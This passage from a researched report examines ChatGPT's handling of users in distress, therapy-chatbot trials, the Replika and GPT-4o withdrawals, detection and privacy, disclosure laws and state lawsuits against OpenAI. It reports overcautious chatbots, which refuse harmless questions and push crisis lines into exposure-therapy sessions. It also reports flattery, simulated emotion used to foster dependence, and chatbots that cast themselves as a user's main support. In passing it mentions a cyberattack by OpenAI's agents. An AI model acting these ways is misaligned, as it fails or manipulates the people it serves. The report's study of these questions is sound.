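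Continuing the conversation also carries a risk. Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80). Chatbots asked what was stopping the user from seeking outside help in only 2% of the replies that urged it. If a chatbot asked Martin, he might say that he thinks his sister has enough to worry about, and the chatbot could then help him write her a two-line message.

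Nepal and colleagues say that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. They tested models rather than finished products, and their scripted conversations cannot show whether a real person would have called anyone. Existing evidence counts against simply ending the conversation, because people often decline referrals and would then have neither the chatbot nor the helpline. But it does not show that a longer conversation prevents suicide.

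### Therapy chatbots

The best evidence that a chatbot can improve someone's mental health comes from products designed for treatment. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot that experts had tuned for therapy. The trial had 210 participants and found significant reductions in symptoms of depression and anxiety and in the risk of eating disorders. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, call it the most rigorous trial to date.

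They also summarise a combined analysis of 18 trials of therapy chatbots, with 3,477 participants. Depression fell by 0.26 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19, both small effects. The benefit was greatest at about eight weeks, and the analysis found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety three months after treatment.

These results do not transfer directly to ChatGPT. Therabot's developers built it for a few conditions and studied it under supervision, so people could watch for mistakes. A general-purpose chatbot has to handle any condition, usually with nobody watching, and its developer may replace the model within months. Trials of therapy chatbots also tend to exclude people at acute risk, according to Varadarajan and colleagues, so they provide the least evidence about the users at the center of this dispute. Participants in trials of digital therapy also use the products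 much more than ordinary users do.

General-purpose models also make poor therapists in some situations where treatment requires discomfort. In exposure therapy for trauma, a patient deliberately stays with a painful memory until it becomes more bearable. Suhas and colleagues gave four models 250 scenes from such sessions. Other models judged the replies and flagged 274 cases in which a model brought up crisis lines or emergency services during the exercise. One model responded to a patient's memory of being held hostage as if it were happening at that moment, advising the patient to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene.

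The researchers blame safety training, but they did not compare models with and without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for only two of the 274 cases, so a model can have strong safeguards and still avoid this mistake. The judges also agreed poorly on whether replies were therapeutically appropriate. A reply that spoils an exercise in a therapist's office might be sensible for someone reliving an assault alone at home, because the chatbot cannot check who else is in the room.

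### Taking away Replika's role-play and GPT-4o

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual material. The company responded by abruptly removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. Chatbots that had returned their users' advances now answered "let's change the subject".

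*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The negative share of posts increased by about 11 percentage points. That share fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022 and by four after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the rise. Moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines.

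The posts show that many users were upset, but not how many became ill. Software classified the emotions in the posts, and a post demanding a refund also counts as negative. Sadness was the most common emotion after the change, but not reliably more common than anger, fear or surprise. Some users who had never paid for erotic role-play also complained that their companion's personality had changed, so the new content rule may have affected more than erotic role-play.

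When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, it changed the model, not its content rules. It made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, restored GPT-4o for paying users after protests, and retired it in February 2026. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users described GPT-4o as a companion or substitute therapist and called its successors "cold" and "soulless". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a user who wrote that GPT-4o's removal "feels like losing a companion".

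*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found signs of a personal attachment in 402 of them (27%). Other posts complained about losing a reliable tool for work or the right to choose a model, so the number of protesters would greatly overstate how many people were grieving for the model.

The users who mourned had clearly become attached before the loss. In a separate survey by De Freitas and colleagues, 101 Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close than to a close relative. The researchers recruited them from Replika forums, where devoted users gather. The British trial of warmer and colder chatbots gives stronger evidence that a developer's choices can produce attachment.

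This does not excuse an abrupt withdrawal. If Elena suddenly stops recognizing Martin, the company has hurt him, even if it should never have offered him Elena. But his pain does not show that he would have been worse off if he had never started talking to her. Similarly, people who stop taking sleeping pills after years may sleep badly for weeks, which is a reason to stop gradually but is little evidence about whether a new patient should start.

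Replika restored erotic role-play in March 2023, but only for people who had joined before February. People who joined later started without a feature that earlier users had from the start. Comparing how the two groups fared in their first months of use would help separate the harm of losing the feature from the harm of never having it, although the groups might differ in other ways.

Both episodes give companies a reason to warn users and phase out a feature slowly. They are also a reason to hesitate before introducing one, because removing it later may hurt people. OpenAI shelved adult mode before release, which disappointed some adults, but no one lost a companion they already had.

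### Privacy and silence

To detect a remark like Martin's, software has to examine the conversations of people who are in no danger. Most alarms are false at realistic error rates, so human reviewers would mostly read the private thoughts of people who did not need help. Those thoughts might concern an affair, an abortion or a crime, and someone could lose a job or a marriage because of a leak.

A false alarm can also make a conversation feel less private. One man told Tang and colleagues that when he mentioned feeling tired after a single drink now that he was older, the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. He began to wonder what the company would do with his information, because "they don't seem to be on your side anymore". Another user was asking about prayer when the chatbot said it could not break curses for her.

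People might hide what they feel if they know a chatbot can alert someone. One clinician said that when she has to act on a client's suicidal intent, the client may tell her nothing more. A fifth of survey participants used AI partly because they feared telling a professional, and they would have a similar reason to stop confiding in a chatbot that could send alerts.

Whether alerts are still worthwhile depends on how many people stop speaking openly because of them. Suppose a supportive reply with a helpline number prevents serious harm for 10 of every 100 people at risk who speak openly, and adding an alert raises that to 15. If alerts make a share *c* of these people stop speaking openly, the number helped becomes 15 × (1 − *c*). Alerts do more good as long as *c* is below one-third. If *c* is one-half, only 7.5 people are helped, compared with 10 without alerts. These numbers are invented,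 and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for a general-purpose chatbot.

People may not object to detection itself. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, participants rated crisis detection 4.16 out of 5 for importance, slightly above emotional warmth (3.99) and below honesty about the limits of privacy (4.34). Therapists explain at the start when they may have to break confidentiality, and a chatbot could do the same. Users also have less reason to feel watched by a feature they choose to turn on, such as Trusted Contact.

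### Which rules cause which costs

Loosening content rules would remove only some of these costs.

| Cost to users | Main cause | Would looser content rules remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adults cannot get lawful erotica, or get refusals to harmless questions | Content rules | Yes, for the subjects they permit |
| Replika users lost an intimate companion | A content rule tightened suddenly | Only if the company never tightened it again |
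| GPT-4o users lost a familiar personality | Replacement of the model | No |
| People in distress get a script or an unwanted referral | Distress safeguards | No |
| Software and reviewers examine private messages, and some people go quiet | Distress safeguards | No |

Altman's plan could even make monitoring a greater burden on users. A company that stops restricting everyone has to rely more on finding the people at risk, which it can do only by examining more of what its users write or by acting on weaker signs of danger.

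## Who decides when the safeguards are good enough

Altman did not need anyone's permission to announce that OpenAI would relax ChatGPT's restrictions. OpenAI wrote the rules, built the safeguards, designed the tests and decided that the results were good enough. Critics want outsiders to have a say in that decision, or at least to see the evidence behind it. Few laws require either, and much of the dispute has moved to the courts as a result.

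### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

When Altman posted his claim on 14 October 2025, the public had little evidence to check it against. In August, OpenAI had said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer undesirable replies in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o, but not how many either model gave. It did not publish the test scores for its 3 October update until 27 October.

Those scores showed a large improvement, so OpenAI could have made a stronger case by releasing them first. When a company announces its decision before its evidence, outsiders can't tell whether worse results would have changed the decision.

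The table compares what Adler and the former federal officials requested with what OpenAI appears to have published by early December 2026.

| What critics wanted | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|
| Regular figures on users in distress | One set of estimates, in October 2025 |
| Test results over time | Scores in later system cards, though the tests and graders have changed |
| Detailed methods | Definitions and sample replies, but not the precision and recall of its detectors |
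| Independent audits | None of its distress safeguards |

OpenAI has kept some of its promises. In February 2026, it said it would share more about tests that simulate long mental-health conversations, and in March it reported scores from simulated conversations. It also gave MIT researchers a role in its 2025 trial of ChatGPT's emotional effects. But outsiders still can't compare the share of users in distress before and after a release.

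A safety committee of OpenAI's non-profit parent can halt a release, under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025. The committee could overrule Altman, but its members are directors of the non-profit, so it doesn't provide the independent scrutiny that critics requested.

### What the law requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243, the state's law on companion chatbots, the day before Altman's announcement. The table shows whether this and other laws cover a product like ChatGPT, and whether loosening its content rules would trigger a legal duty.

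| Law | Covers a general-purpose chatbot? | Duty triggered by looser content rules? |
|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 243 | Very probably | No |
| New York, General Business Law, Article 47 | Arguable | No |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Yes, if it runs on one of the most powerful models | Only if the developer also releases a new or substantially modified model |
| UK, Online Safety Act 2023 | If it searches the web or lets users share content with each other | Yes, a risk assessment before any significant change |
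| EU, Digital Services Act | If the European Commission designates it as a very large service | Yes, a risk assessment before a change likely to have a critical impact |
| Australia, online-safety codes | If it can produce restricted material | Permitting erotica brings a duty to keep it from children |

California's Senate Bill 243 defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what the chatbot can do, not how the company markets it. Bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help are exempt, but people use ChatGPT for much more than that.

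Since January 2026, a company may offer such a chatbot only if it has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish details of it. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law sets no minimum share of suicidal users whom the chatbot must recognise, so a company could have a protocol and its chatbot could still miss a remark like Martin's.

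From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The public will then have a regular figure, but like the hotline totals OpenAI cited against Common Sense Media, it can rise simply because more people use the chatbot.

The law's limits on sexual material would have had little effect on adult mode. They apply only to users the company knows are minors, and they cover explicit images and direct suggestions that the minor engage in explicit conduct. OpenAI planned to offer only text. If its software had mistaken a 15-year-old for an adult, the company would not have known she was a minor. Even if it had known, a written love scene might not have broken the law.

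Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, Assembly Bill 1064, on the same day. It would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit conversation. The bill was closer to Adler's position because it would have required companies to meet a standard before offering the product. Newsom objected that it could amount to a ban on chatbots for minors.

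California links disclosure to release. Under Senate Bill 53, developers of the most powerful models must publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified one. But the risk assessments that large developers must summarise concern catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and don't cover harm to many users one at a time.

New York's AI companion law has applied since November 2025. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue.

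ChatGPT can do all three, but the law excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is such a system. That argument would weaken if the company promoted a version that acts like a friend. Loosening the rules on personality could therefore bring a chatbot under the law, even though the change itself triggers no review.

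Washington and Oregon adopted companion-chatbot laws in 2026. The GUARD Act, as senators introduced it in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although his proposal for a national law was supposed to leave state child-safety rules alone.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, can demand information from companies without accusing them of wrongdoing. In September 2025, it ordered OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Instagram, Snap, xAI and the developer of Character.AI to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers before and after release. Their answers could fill several gaps in the public record, but the inquiry focuses on minors, and most of OpenAI's users are adults.

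### Risk assessments before a change

British and European law comes closer to requiring a company to check its safeguards before it loosens a rule. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a covered service must assess the risk of illegal content before making any significant change to its design or operation. If children are likely to use the service, it must also assess the risks to them. Ofcom, the regulator, said in November 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that search several websites, which probably includes ChatGPT's search feature. The Act largely didn't cover private conversations with chatbots that had no search or sharing function. In February 2026, the government promised to extend the duties on illegal content, which includes encouraging suicide, to all chatbots.

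The Act's age-check rules for pornography exclude text-only material, so they would not have applied to adult mode. California's limits on sexual material probably would not have applied either. Lawmakers in both places wrote these rules mainly with images in mind, while the advisers who opposed adult mode were worried that users would become dependent on conversations with the chatbot.

In the EU, the largest online services, those with at least 45 million monthly users, must assess risks to users' mental wellbeing every year and before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, but the duty begins only after the Commission formally designates a service. The EU's AI Act separately bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting weaknesses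 due to age, disability or social circumstances. The ban on exploiting weaknesses might protect a person with a mental illness but not a lonely adult.

Australia's codes, which have applied to chatbots since March 2026, focus on keeping sexual and self-harm material away from children. They would have required OpenAI to put serious age checks in place before launching adult mode there, but they don't stop adults from using it.

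None of these systems requires a company to convince an outside body before it can sell a product, as drug regulation does. The British and European rules let the company do its own assessment first, but they would create a dated record of what it knew before the change, which a regulator could later demand to see.

### Attorneys general turn to the courts

State attorneys general first tried persuasion. In August 2025, 44 of them warned OpenAI and other companies about sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, met Altman the following month and came away "encouraged". Three weeks later, Altman announced the looser rules.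 In December, a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote again to demand stronger safeguards.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accuses the company of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten counts, including four for deceptive or unfair trade practices, two for negligence and two for product liability. According to PPC Land, the complaint cites LinkedIn advertisements that assured parents of "always-on teen safety protections".

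Several states also subpoenaed OpenAI that month, and the company told Fortune (2026) that it would respond "constructively". New York and California lead the investigation, which covers safeguards, data and the ways ChatGPT keeps people engaged, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. California sued OpenAI in November over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents, not over users in distress.

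On 14 October 2026, exactly a year after Altman's announcement, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states share lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. Their main charge is that OpenAI claimed without basis that a harmful product was safe. They say it created a false impression of caution through its non-profit status, an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, and the minimum ages it gave for its app. They also accuse it of using flattery and simulated emotion to make people dependent on the product.

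A state consumer-protection claim avoids some of the difficulty of proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. The laws differ between states, but a state can often win by showing that a company misled the public. The missing parental alerts that Common Sense Media reported could be useful evidence if OpenAI had promised parents more than it delivered.

OpenAI could answer that a protection can exist without catching every case, and that a statement about its mission is an aspiration. Altman claimed that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate" the problem, and the scores published later that month support him if the word means reduce. They are much weaker support if users reasonably understood him to mean that the danger had largely passed, because they measured improvement on tests the company had written itself.

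The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). They may get both by settling. Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement, which included new safety measures, over teenagers' use of social media, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). If OpenAI settled on similar terms, its lawyers and the states' lawyers would decide what counted as adequate protection.

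OpenAI told Levy that it had already built protections for children and would keep improving them. It said it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". That is a reasonable objection to setting rules through lawsuits, since a settlement with OpenAI would not bind xAI, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI's own statements were misleading.

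### The coordinated cases in California

Families and individual users have brought most of their cases in California's state courts. In November 2025, lawyers for seven new plaintiffs asked for a single judge to handle their cases together with the Raine family's. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) granted the request on 3 February. By then there were 12 cases, which became Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, known as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases.

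OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it. Coordination avoids contradictory rulings and repeated requests for the same documents, but it can slow down the cases that are furthest ahead. The order paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over, including the Raines' case, which was already more than five months old.

Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the proceeding. In August 2026, he appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which also lists Microsoft as a defendant. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 cases by 1 December. It appears that no trial date has been announced and no court has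 ruled on whether OpenAI is liable.

A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would put it outside strict product liability. The families would then have to rely on claims such as negligence, which require proof that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. If ChatGPT is a product, they could win by showing that a defective design caused the harm, even if OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

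California's test for a defective design would also shift the burden of proof. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 California Supreme Court decision, once a plaintiff shows that a design caused an injury, the manufacturer can be liable unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Adler wants OpenAI to carry a similar burden before it loosens its rules, but in court the company would carry it only after someone had been hurt and had proved the cause. OpenAI could also cite the comfort and usefulness of a warm chatbot as benefits, so a jury might have to weigh much the same considerations as Altman did.

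An early federal ruling in the Character.AI case gives some indication of how courts may treat these arguments. The judge rejected the company's free-speech defence when she let the case proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes. Her ruling does not bind Schulman. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

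In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg denied OpenAI's request to pause a federal wrongful-death suit until the California proceeding was resolved, even though the suit shared key facts with one of the state cases. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that the risk of self-harm may differ from the risk of harm to others. State and federal courts could therefore reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

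### What internal documents could show

Before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. In their petition, the plaintiffs predict that discovery will involve terabytes of data. According to the National Law Review, discovery will be "the real battleground", with plaintiffs seeking safety evaluations, product plans and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful responses from a model.

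These records could answer several questions that outside researchers cannot:

- **What Altman knew on 14 October 2025.** Drafts and test results would show whether OpenAI had evidence that it had reduced the danger, and whether anyone inside the company disagreed.
- **How well the detectors work.** OpenAI's thresholds, false-alarm rates and review logs would show how many people its systems flagged and how often a person read the conversation. In the Raine case, they could show what happened after the alleged flags.
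- **What OpenAI traded for engagement.** Messages between staff could explain the decision to release the flattering update of April 2025, and show whether the company made similar choices later.
- **Whether one version harmed more people than another.** If OpenAI recorded signs of distress during its A/B tests, the results could reveal reactions too rare for the published trials to detect.

The last kind of evidence would be the most valuable, because it could separate the chatbot's effect from the user's existing illness. But OpenAI may never have analysed its tests that way. Discovery can force a company to hand over what it has, and experts may be able to analyse the data, but a plaintiff generally can't make the company run a new experiment.

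Most of the early cases involve GPT-4o, but some newer ones involve later models. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, filed one in October over a 15-year-old who died in April 2026 after conversations about philosophy. His case concerns how ChatGPT behaved on a subject that no content rule prohibits, so it is more relevant to the critics' argument about design than to the dispute over erotica.

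OpenAI asks people to "reserve judgment" until the facts emerge in court, because the first filings often leave out important circumstances. That is reasonable, since complaints quote the worst messages and a full chat history may look different. But the public may never see that history or the company's internal records. Courts often let companies keep documents confidential, with good reason when they contain a dead teenager's private thoughts. A settlement could also end the cases before a judge or jury weighs the evidence in public.
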